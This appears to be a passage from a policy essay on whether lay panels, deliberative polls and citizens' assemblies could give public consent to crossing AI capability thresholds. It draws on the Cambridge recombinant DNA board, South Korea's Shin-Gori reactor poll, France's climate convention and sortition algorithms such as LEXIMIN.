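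The city council held two packed hearings. Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist who needed the laboratory, replied that no such experiment had produced an organism known to be dangerous, and compared the risk to crossing the street. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast that draws on recordings of the hearings, includes Clem's account of his reasoning. He said he could not assess the risk himself, so he looked at who had written the safety rules and found that it was largely researchers with an interest in the work.

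Vellucci proposed a two-year ban. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Two extensions brought the moratorium to seven months.

The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members, and a panel of scientists because he doubted he could find any who had not made up their minds. He chose residents with different backgrounds, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and two doctors. Sheldon Krimsky, an academic sympathetic to the critics, also served. Accounts of the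 panel's size range from seven to nine members. Sullivan chose the panel thoughtfully, but he did not draw lots, and residents had only his word that the choice was fair.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and could hire consultants with his approval. The members met twice a week for more than four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler describes the board as a citizens' court that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

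In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. It wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept that risk, which is very close to requiring informed public consent. The board's few members could not accept a risk for about 100,000 residents, so the authority had to come from the elected council, which passed the rules 9–0 on 7 February.

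The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned any experiment more hazardous than P3 work with "EK2" organisms, bacteria weakened so that they rarely survive outside a laboratory. Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, monitor workers for signs of infection and report unusual illnesses. The ordinance created a city committee to review every proposal and inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their facilities. Researchers still needed the committee's approval if the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower risk category, whereas AI developers face no comparable check when they rewrite their own thresholds.

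Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board impressed both George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it. Meselson still thought the EK2 rule was stricter than P3 work required. Other scientists resented the rules. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists borrowed bench space elsewhere.

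*Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) argues that Cambridge's fame as a model of public participation is partly a myth. Most of the rules followed the NIH guidelines, and several people who made the episode famous had a stake in it, including Krimsky, who served on the board and then wrote a leading history of the controversy. Scheffler found that another ordinance accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and that by 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The biotechnology company Biogen helped revive the rules in 1980 because it wanted regulation settled before it invested in the city. A version of the committee still exists. Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere.

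### How far Cambridge resembles AI

The Cambridge case resembles AI in several ways. Researchers had paused voluntarily and written their own safety rules, experts disagreed in public, and outsiders asked why the people who wanted to do the work should also regulate it. The argument about competitors came up too. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who guided the new rules through the council, said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

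Most of the differences make AI harder to govern this way. Cambridge could inspect a building and close it, but if a developer's model leaked, no city or country could shut down every computer that ran a copy. The board could also question biologists who understood the experiments and opposed them, including some in Harvard's own departments. Few people outside a frontier developer know its unreleased model that well. The board took about five months to reach its verdict, whereas OpenAI evaluated Astra and chose its response within days. A five-month review of each new model would be possible only if competitors had to wait as well.

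Waiting also happened to reduce the uncertainty in Cambridge, and it did little harm. Biologists developed weaker bacteria and ran some of the experiments people had feared. The results were reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so far that Harvard never used its P3 laboratory for P3 work. AI developers expect the opposite trend in at least one respect, since they think models will become harder to monitor as they improve.

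Because the danger never materialised, the Cambridge case doesn't show whether a lay board would have refused research that should have been refused. The board's narrow question also excluded some issues. George Church, a geneticist who took part in the early research, says the debate dealt almost entirely with accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. The board treated the wider philosophical issues as outside its remit. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified against the research, recalls that scientists who spoke publicly about the freedom of research were at the same time filing patents and starting companies. Patients would want to know about such interests before trusting a doctor's advice.

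### Small panels and the pressure to agree

A panel of 15 is too small to represent a population. Suppose 60% of a country opposes crossing a capability threshold. If organisers draw 15 people purely at random, the chance that most of them will support crossing it is about one in five. The chance that the panel will include nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the country is also about one in five. With 100 people, the chance of a majority in support falls below 3%, and the chance of missing the group is close to zero.

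Defenders of the method reply that a consensus conference is meant to find out what thoughtful people worry about once they know the facts, which a dozen varied people can do quite well without being a survey sample. They add that panellists can speak for public values because they have no professional or political interest to protect. According to Participedia, organisers should not use a consensus conference to make decisions or treat it as representing a whole society. This is a good defence of consensus conferences as advice, but those who make it give up any claim that the conferences could authorise a risky step by themselves.

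The demand for consensus is a more serious problem for consent. One member of the Cambridge board compared its final stage to a jury whose members reach agreement by "wearing one another out". In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed how strong the pressure to agree can be. He asked people to match the length of lines, an easy task, after actors in the room had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors in about 37% of their answers. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. A doubter on a panel of 15 is therefore in a much better position with one ally than with none, but many doubters on such a small panel will have none.

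Defenders can point to evidence that real panels resist pressure to conform better than Asch's subjects did. After the 2008 US forum, participants expressed very high support for their own site's conclusions in private individual questionnaires. The six sites also wrote separate reports that overlapped heavily, though they had read the same briefing and talked to one another online. Panel members have days to argue, and a consensus rule gives a stubborn minority some power because the others cannot outvote it.

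That power often leads to vague conclusions. Nearly all the US sites agreed that development should maximise the benefits of enhancement, but hardly anyone would dispute that, and it settles no particular case. If 15 people wrote an agreed report on a capability threshold, they might likewise call for "strong safeguards" even though five of them privately wanted to refuse. This may be acceptable if the panel is only giving advice, but if the report is meant to show consent, the five refusals are among the most important things to know. Organisers could fix much of this problem by taking a secret vote before the panel drafts its report and publishing the count.

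The method also depends on an organiser that people trust, because organisers write the briefing and influence which experts the panel hears. The Danish Board had a mandate from parliament and built up its reputation over more than 20 conferences. If an AI developer paid for an identical procedure, few people would trust the result. Despite the Board's public status, the Danish government dissolved it in 2011, according to Participedia, and a private foundation took over its work.

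## Deliberative polls

In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they deliberate. The sample is larger than the panel in a consensus conference, which is too small to represent a country and produces one agreed report. Fishkin explained in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, written for South Koreans about to try the method, that he wanted to know what people would think "under good conditions for thinking about the issue".

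Ordinary polls can't easily show this, because many respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Fishkin cites Americans who gave pollsters opinions on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. A pollster who asked today whether AI should be allowed past a log-perplexity of 0.70 would probably get many similar answers.

### How the method works

Organisers draw a random sample and give everyone in it a questionnaire. People who agree to deliberate then receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each option. An advisory group checks the briefing beforehand for balance and accuracy. At the event, organisers divide participants at random into groups of 12 to 15. A trained moderator keeps each discussion civil but supplies no facts.

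Each group agrees on questions for the experts. All the groups then meet in a plenary session, where experts who disagree with one another answer those questions without giving speeches. After several rounds, participants fill in the questionnaire again. Organisers should also survey a control group of people from the original sample who did not deliberate.

Groups don't have to reach a consensus, because Fishkin wants to measure what individuals think and a demand for consensus would distort the measurement. Participants who went along with their group in discussion can still answer differently on the questionnaire, so the results include dissenters whom an agreed report might hide.

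The drawback is that participants can only choose among answers that someone else wrote. They can't add a condition of their own to the questionnaire, as a Danish panel could to its report.

### What the numbers can show

If a share p of n randomly chosen people give some answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At its widest, when p is 50%, it is about 6.9 percentage points for 202 people and about 13.6 for 52. If 56% of a sample of 202 favoured crossing a threshold, the public as a whole might still be evenly split. A higher bar for approval does not remove the problem. If the law required two-thirds support, about 73% of a sample of 202 would have to be in favour before organisers could be confident that the public had met the requirement.

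Changes of opinion are easier to measure than levels of support, because organisers question the same people twice and only those who switch affect the result. If a share a of participants moves towards a proposal and a share b moves away, the net change is a − b and its margin of error is 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n). If 15% of 202 people move towards a limit on AI and 5% move away, the net change is 10 points, give or take 6. If 30% move towards it and 20% away, the net change is still 10 points, but the margin grows to 9.7, so the shift is barely distinguishable from chance.

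The control group helps separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of outside events. For example, support for a limit might rise from 50% to 65% among participants in the same week that an AI agent attacks a hospital. If support in the control group, whose members also see the news, rises from 50% to 60%, the effect of deliberating is (65 − 50) − (60 − 50), or 5 points, rather than the 15 that organisers without a control group might have announced.

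A control group can't reveal whether a briefing was slanted or which part of the process changed people's minds, because the briefing is one part of a process that only the participants go through. Extra questionnaires help with the second problem. In 2012 the Japanese government held a deliberative poll on the future of nuclear power with 285 participants, who answered the same questions three times. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for ending nuclear power started at 32.6%, reached 41.1% after participants had read the briefing, and ended at 46.7% after the forum. More than half of the rise therefore came before the forum began.

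### The Shin-Gori reactors

South Korea went further in 2017 and used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. This is the clearest case of a sample of ordinary people deciding whether a risky project went ahead.

Moon Jae-in won the presidency that May after promising to phase out nuclear power and scrap Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two reactors near the south-eastern city of Ulsan. But builders had completed almost 29% of the work, at a cost of 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion), and local people expected jobs from the project. Moon's government paused construction for three months and handed the decision to a deliberative poll. He promised to accept the result unconditionally, according to *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021).

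A committee of nine ran the process. Supporters and opponents of the reactors had each seen the list of candidates and named those they wanted to exclude. The committee surveyed 20,006 people by phone, and 5,981 were willing to take part. It drew 500 of them at random within groups defined by gender, age and opinion of the reactors, so that supporters, opponents and undecided people each had their share of places. On 16 September, 478 came to an orientation session, and 471 stayed until the final vote.

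Participedia gives the fullest account of the process. Each participant received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the background chapters, and each side wrote its own case. The case for the reactors came first in half the copies and second in the rest. A panel of nuclear experts checked every number in the book, but nobody checked the other claims. Participants could also watch 11 video lectures, mostly by the two sides, and put questions to experts for about a month.

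The participants then spent three days together in Cheonan, from 13 to 15 October. Sessions covered the general case, safety and the environment, economics, and the final decision. In each session, the two sides gave presentations and participants talked in groups of nine or ten for an hour. Each group then put one question to each side. The side had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and the side had one more minute to reply.

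Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) found in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* that about 130 participants were undecided before the three days and about 13 afterwards. Most of the undecided ended up supporting the completion of the reactors (Isozaki, 2018, *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*). Kim Ji-hyung, who chaired the committee, said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

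The final result was 59.5% for resuming construction and 40.5% for stopping it permanently. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives the raw count as 275 to 196, so 40 people switching from resuming to stopping would have reversed it. The standard formula gives a margin of error of 4.5 points for a sample of 471. The committee reported 3.6 points (VnExpress, *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*), probably because it had matched the sample to the country's initial opinions. The majority was well outside both margins.

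On long-term policy, however, 53.2% of the same participants wanted to reduce nuclear power, 35.5% to keep it at the same level and 9.7% to expand it. Isozaki reads the two answers as a practical compromise by people who wanted fewer reactors in the country but doubted that renewable energy could replace these two soon. A referendum with a single question on the reactors would not have recorded their views on long-term policy.

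The committee announced the result on 20 October. Two days later Moon accepted it, though it went against his election pledge, and asked the people who had voted for that pledge to accept it too (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*). Construction resumed, but the pause had cost about 100 billion won, roughly 6% of what had already been spent on the project, and the opposition demanded an apology for the waste. The reactors' operator later set up a group of local residents to observe the building work, and Asia Economy reported that the group was still running after five years.

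The advice to reduce nuclear power guided policy for less time. Moon barred further new reactors and planned to cut the number in operation to 14 by 2038. A later government approved two more, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, in 2023 (World Nuclear News' *Construction starts for Shin Hanul 4*). In January 2026 officials were preparing to build another two, and cited a survey in which 70% of respondents wanted new plants to go ahead as planned (Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*). Moon's promise was enough to decide a construction project during his term, but it could not bind his successors on energy policy.

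### Who set the terms in Korea

Huang and colleagues are much more critical. They interviewed campaigners and academics and concluded that the government had kept control of the process. It chose to ask about two partly built reactors instead of nuclear energy in general, and it set a three-month timetable to fit the ministry's next electricity plan. It also refused anti-nuclear groups' request to give extra weight to young people and residents near the plants.

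The complaint about residents is serious for consent because they would suffer most from an accident, yet a district with 1% of the population would get about five places on average in a national sample of 471. Giving residents extra places would have made the sample less representative of the country, so organisers have to decide whether to measure the opinion of everyone who votes or of everyone in danger. These two groups differ even more for a global risk from AI, because most of the people in danger live in other countries. Giving the young more weight might not have helped the anti-nuclear side, since many young participants came to support finishing the reactors.

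Some critics suspected that Moon wanted cover for dropping an awkward pledge. The Dissolve's *Nuclear Twins Born Out of a Wrong Question* argued that the poll had asked the wrong question and that an elected government should have kept its word. Voters choose a president for many reasons at once, so although Moon had a mandate of a sort, his election could not show how many of them wanted these reactors scrapped once they had heard both sides.

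Moon's promise may also have improved the deliberation. In *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, Shin and Lee (2021) compare two Korean exercises on nuclear policy and argue that deliberation works better when participants expect the government to accept their conclusions. The 471 participants gave up a weekend and a month of evenings, and they would probably have taken the work less seriously if they had thought a ministry might ignore their report.

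### What polls on AI have asked

The best-documented deliberative poll on AI took place in October 2023, when Meta asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. The poll had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human, use a person's past conversations or discuss offensive topics.

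After deliberating, more people in every country thought that AI had a positive impact:

| Country | Participants | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

These figures compare participants with their earlier selves and do not subtract any change in the control groups. Participants became more critical of the technology on some questions and less critical on others. Agreement that chatbots copy biases from their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The belief that chatbots would cause students to lose their ability to think critically became less common everywhere, falling 7.1 points in Brazil but only 0.7 in the United States.

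Some of the small shifts could be due to chance. With 38 proposals in four countries, there are 152 before-and-after comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual 5% significance test even if deliberation had changed nobody's mind. The rise in Spain passed a much stricter test than the rises in the other three countries did.

Chang and colleagues say that their results apply to each country's general population, but this claim seems too broad. The polling firm YouGov recruited from panels of people who had volunteered to answer surveys. Of the roughly 16,000 people it interviewed, a third were interested in deliberating and fewer than one in ten took part. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% completed the process, compared with 74% of the controls, who only had to answer another questionnaire. The deliberators may therefore have been keener on the subject than the controls. YouGov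 weighted the results for traits such as age, gender and education, but that cannot correct for differences in enthusiasm.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, turned to AI regulation in October 2025. Its paper *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covered algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. For an answer near 50%, the national participants would have to differ from their controls by about 9 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. The Colorado participants would have to differ from theirs by about 18 points, so only a very large effect would have been detectable.

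Unlike the Korean poll, this one came with no government promise to follow its result. In 2026 Colorado's legislature removed from the state's AI law much of what participants had discussed, including companies' duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

In November 2025 the lab ran a forum on AI agents for six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, with 503 participants in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. Participants became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The lab announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

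A controlled study in the journal *AI & Society* comes closest to testing how knowledge affects opinion. Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and three colleagues asked people about using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and inform parole decisions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page reports their main finding, that participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The control group makes it more credible that the deliberation caused the change. It would be rash to expect the same change on a capability threshold, because AI refugee placement is a definite service with limited risks, while a fair briefing on a threshold would have to describe disasters that nobody can rule out.

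As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run a deliberative poll on whether developers may cross a capability threshold. The lab's index, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes polls on chatbots, agents and the use of AI against misinformation in Taiwan. The lab's page on a 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, adds the topic of AI in schools. All of these concern how people should use AI, or how it should treat them, once a company has built it.

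### Who talks, who pays and which way opinions move

Random selection can put a cleaner and a professor at the same table, but it does not ensure that they speak equally. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people others already find authoritative, and pointed to juries, where men and the better educated tend to speak more. Short sessions make this worse. In Korea, an hour shared among nine or ten people left six or seven minutes each on average, minus the time spent drafting the group's questions, and participants complained that they had too little time to talk.

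Organisers have tried to fix this with technology. The online platform for the Meta forum managed the queue of speakers, prompted silent participants to speak and intervened when someone was rude. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Fishkin and three colleagues looked for the damage that Sanders feared. They examined small groups from 21 deliberative polls and found that the groups did not routinely move towards the views of their more advantaged members. This result is reassuring and draws on a large body of data, but Fishkin invented the method, so an independent finding would be more reassuring.

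A related worry is that participants drift towards whatever the organisers want. Meta's participants grew more positive about AI, which was in Meta's interest. During a 2020 deliberation on storing more spent fuel at South Korea's Wolseong nuclear plant, support among local participants rose from 58.6% to 81.4%. Opponents called the result invalid, partly because organisers had left out residents of neighbouring Ulsan, as Moon Chaeseok reported in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*.

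Still, deliberation does not always favour the technology or the government that pays for it. The Shin-Gori participants rejected the president's stated position. Matsui (2020) contrasts their verdict with the 2012 poll in Japan, where support for abolishing nuclear power grew significantly. Participants in the 2008 US forum also became more doubtful about the benefits of human enhancement.

Smaller influences are harder to rule out. In the final Shin-Gori survey, participants often asked for help for people living near the plants, although the course materials had barely mentioned it. Kim and Yim traced this to the opponents' closing presentation, which dwelt on residents' suffering just before the vote, and concluded that participants gave too much weight to the last thing they had heard. The opponents lost anyway, so the speech evidently didn't decide the result. But the order of speakers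 could decide a closer vote, and organisers could guard against this by varying it between groups, much as the Korean committee did with its sourcebook.

Company funding raises a different problem, because a sponsor can choose questions whose honest answers won't threaten its interests. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions for the later event were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. A participant who thought that nobody should build more capable agents had no obvious place to say so. The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* summarises a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr on how such projects are commissioned.

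Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, defends working with companies by arguing that they otherwise make these decisions in private. Outside academics and nonprofits also vetted the briefings for the 2025 forum. This is a fair defence of the forums as a way to improve products, but Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, also concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asks policymakers to create institutions for public deliberation. Mongolia already has one for its constitution. Since 2017, its law has required a deliberative poll before parliament considers an amendment, so politicians cannot skip the poll when they expect to dislike the result.

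## Citizens' assemblies

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, which usually takes several weekends. They then vote on the recommendations, whereas members of a Danish panel all have to agree. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies on public decisions by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them.

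### From the invitation to the vote

A small assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland followed the usual steps in November 2025. The AI centre of EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Swiss statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The organisers sent each one a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to spend two weekends discussing it. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and free to come, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group.

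On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard a professor explain how AI works and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day they questioned more experts, then split into small groups to list the issues that worried or interested them most. After a preference vote they had eight clusters of issues. On the third day they merged these into five and wrote objectives for each. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and edited the wording on a large screen.

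Assemblies with more time hear more witnesses, including campaigners and companies with a stake in the result, and take their recommendations through several drafts. Organisers also have to decide how large a majority a recommendation needs. DemocracyNext wants assemblies to look for common ground that a supermajority can support. A supermajority rule would also reduce the risk that an unrepresentative sample approves crossing a capability threshold when most of the public would oppose it. Suppose 45% of people would support crossing the threshold after hearing the evidence. If organisers drew 100 people at random, there would be about a 13% chance that a majority of them would support crossing it, but less than a one in 100,000 chance that at least two-thirds would.

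### How the lottery works

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical response rate to invitations at between 2% and 5%. The people who accept are also unrepresentative. Graduates, for instance, volunteer more often than others. Organisers therefore choose whom to invite by lottery, then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, using quotas to keep the assembly close to the make-up of the population.

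In Germany, towns hold the population registers, so in the first lottery organisers have to draw towns before they can draw people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests ways of doing this with data from Germany's assembly on nutrition.

Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people in a country where 35% of adults are graduates, and 400 volunteer, of whom 240 are graduates. The assembly has 100 seats, and organisers reserve 35 of them for graduates. A graduate who volunteered then has about a 15% chance of a seat (35/240), compared with about 41% for a non-graduate (65/160). A plain lottery would have given every volunteer a 25% chance, but graduates would have filled about 60 seats.

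The quota is fair to graduates because it only offsets their greater readiness to volunteer. About 3,500 graduates received an invitation and 35 of them got a seat, while 6,500 non-graduates received one and 65 got a seat, which is 1% of each group.

With a single quota, organisers could do this sum by hand. The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had quotas in four to eight categories at once, and then it matters which volunteers can serve together. Take a tiny panel with two seats, which must include exactly one graduate and exactly one person under 30. There are eight volunteers:

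- Ana, a young graduate
- Ben, an older non-graduate
- three older graduates
- three young non-graduates

Ana can serve only with Ben, because anyone else would break a quota. Any of the older graduates can serve with any of the young non-graduates, which makes nine more possible panels. If organisers pick one of the ten panels at random, Ana and Ben each have a 10% chance of serving, and everyone else has a 30% chance.

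LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues designed, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. In this example, it would give Ana and Ben's panel a 25% chance and share the remaining 75% among panels drawn from the other six people, so that each of the eight had a 25% chance.

A real assembly has too many possible panels to list. LEXIMIN starts with a few and calculates the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates. When no new panel would help, the lottery is as fair as possible, and the organisers draw one panel from it. For the ten real assemblies, the calculation took between one second and 67 minutes.

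The most common earlier algorithm picked members one at a time and avoided people who might make the quotas harder to meet later. This almost excluded volunteers who had several over-represented traits. When 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats in one case, their average chance of selection was 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03% under the old algorithm and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Organisers can also let volunteers check their odds. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted LEXIMIN's lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the winning number digit by digit. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%.

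*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), co-written by one of LEXIMIN's inventors, points out that LEXIMIN draws from only a few panels. In the example above, it might pair each older graduate with one particular young non-graduate, so that the two always served together or not at all. The paper's first alternative gives every valid panel the same chance. On real data it produced panels with more varied combinations of traits, but it would leave Ana and Ben with their 10%. A second version fixes each person's chance in advance and then spreads the draw over as many panels as possible. This version seems better for a decision about a shared danger, since everyone exposed to the danger has the same claim to a seat.

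### What quotas cannot correct

People who give up two weekends to talk about AI probably care about it more than their neighbours do. Suppose 20% of the public expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and these people are three times as likely as others to volunteer. They will make up about 43% of the volunteers. If they are spread evenly across ages, regions and levels of education, they will get about 43 of 100 seats even when the assembly meets its quotas for all three.

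The Swiss figures show a mild political version of this. Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 11.2% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 6.8% of those willing to attend and 8.1%, or three people, in the final assembly. The organisers did better on education, bringing the share of graduates down from 49.2% of volunteers to 37.5% of members. Only a tenth of the people who received the questionnaire answered it. The organisers think many others didn't feel they knew enough about AI to reply, and a public decision about AI ought to include those people.

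Ordinary quotas might correct such a bias indirectly if they covered traits that correlate with people's opinions, such as political party. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. They treated 1,151 survey respondents in Britain as a pool of volunteers and used LEXIMIN to draw simulated assemblies from it. Quotas on demographic traits and party did no better than a plain lottery at matching the pool's level of concern about climate change. Adding a quota for climate concern itself improved the match substantially.

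The respondents also chose which candidate in each of several invented pairs would represent them better. Shared politics mattered most, even for an assembly on climate change. Shared concern about the climate came next, ahead of every demographic trait. An assembly on AI could therefore match the country's mix of ages and regions and still look unrepresentative to outsiders, if most of its members were already frightened of AI or very enthusiastic about it when they arrived.

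Organisers can set a quota for opinion. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020 for concern about climate change, as South Korea's reactor poll had done for views on the reactors. For AI, organisers would need a good survey of the whole population to set the target, and volunteers could misreport their views to get a seat. Indifference is harder to deal with, because even if organisers reserve 30 seats for people with no interest in AI, hardly any of them will want to spend their weekends on it.

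### France's Citizens' Convention on Climate

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is the main example of a large assembly on a technical subject. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that began over a rise in fuel tax. He asked 150 people to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

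Recruiters called randomly generated phone numbers and filled quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area, but not for opinions about the climate. Members received about €86 a day, the rate for jurors. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, with a break when the pandemic arrived.

Climate scientists explained the evidence at the first weekend. Members then divided into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Over the following months they questioned more than a hundred experts, officials and lobbyists. A committee of lawyers helped turn their ideas into legal text, and a group of specialists advised on what would work. Critics wondered whether, with so much outside help, the proposals were really the members' own. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded in *"Co-construction"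 in Deliberative Democracy* (2022) that the organisers had a significant influence but left members free to choose.

The convention voted on its proposals in batches and adopted 149, most of them by very large majorities. It proposed requiring owners to renovate poorly insulated buildings by 2040, ending domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, and cutting the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. About two-thirds of members voted against another green idea, a 28-hour working week, and the convention didn't propose raising the fuel tax that had started the protests.

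Within days, Macron rejected the proposals to lower the speed limit, tax large dividends and change the preamble of the constitution. The Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021 included weaker versions of others. The flight ban, for instance, applied only to the handful of routes where the train took less than two and a half hours. Macron promised a referendum on adding the climate to the first article of the constitution, but dropped it when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% of the proposals as adopted unchanged. The government claimed a far higher figure because it included those it had adopted in part. The convention had met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

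The 149 proposals included one that is especially relevant to AI, a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until the government had assessed their effects on health and the climate. In September 2020 Macron dismissed calls for a pause by saying that he did not believe in "the Amish model", and the auction of 5G frequencies began later that month. Macron may well have been right about 5G, whose dangers were much less serious than those of advanced AI. But he had set up the convention himself, and he went ahead despite its request for a delay.

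We can learn less about capability thresholds from the rest of the convention's work, because the government had already settled the main question of values when it set the target of cutting emissions by 40%. Members could decide only how to meet that target. An assembly on a threshold would have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

The speed limit also shows how far members' views can move from the public's. About 60% of the convention voted for it, while polls that summer found roughly three-quarters of French people opposed it. Nine months of study had probably changed members' minds, as intended, but the drivers who would have had to slow down had not done that study. Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention built agreement among its members without winning much support from the wider public.

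### What assemblies on AI have discussed

The Swiss assembly had no such promise from a president. Its 20 proposals included a new federal office for AI, steady funding for research, and an independent body to audit whether companies follow ethical rules. Members also wanted a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In their general message, they summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

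None of the proposals would limit how capable AI may become, which is a little surprising because 63% of respondents to the earlier questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Members chose their own issues, so they were free to propose a limit. But four days is a short time to cover all of AI, and a national office or a training course is easier to agree on than a limit on companies based in California. Organisers who want a judgement on a capability threshold will probably have to ask members for one.

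Members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and said they left with a more favourable view of AI than they had when they arrived. The centre that organised the assembly also supplied its main expert, Marcel Salathé, who spoke on each of the first two days. One of the proposals named EPFL as a possible recipient of research money. This doesn't mean that anyone slanted the evidence, but members could rate only the witnesses they heard and could not know what a less sympathetic expert would have told them.

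South Korea held a larger exercise in September 2026. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) describes a panel of 200 people aged 15 or over, whom a presidential committee recruited by random dialling. They studied for ten days, then met for two days near Seoul to discuss incomes, jobs and public services in an economy transformed by AI. The committee gave half the places to people aged 15 to 34, about twice their share of the population, because they would live with the changes longest. The organisers of the 2017 reactor poll had refused a request to do something similar. In October, 20 members were to join 20 experts to turn the panel's general wishes into specific policy proposals, due in November, so experts would hold half the votes at that stage.

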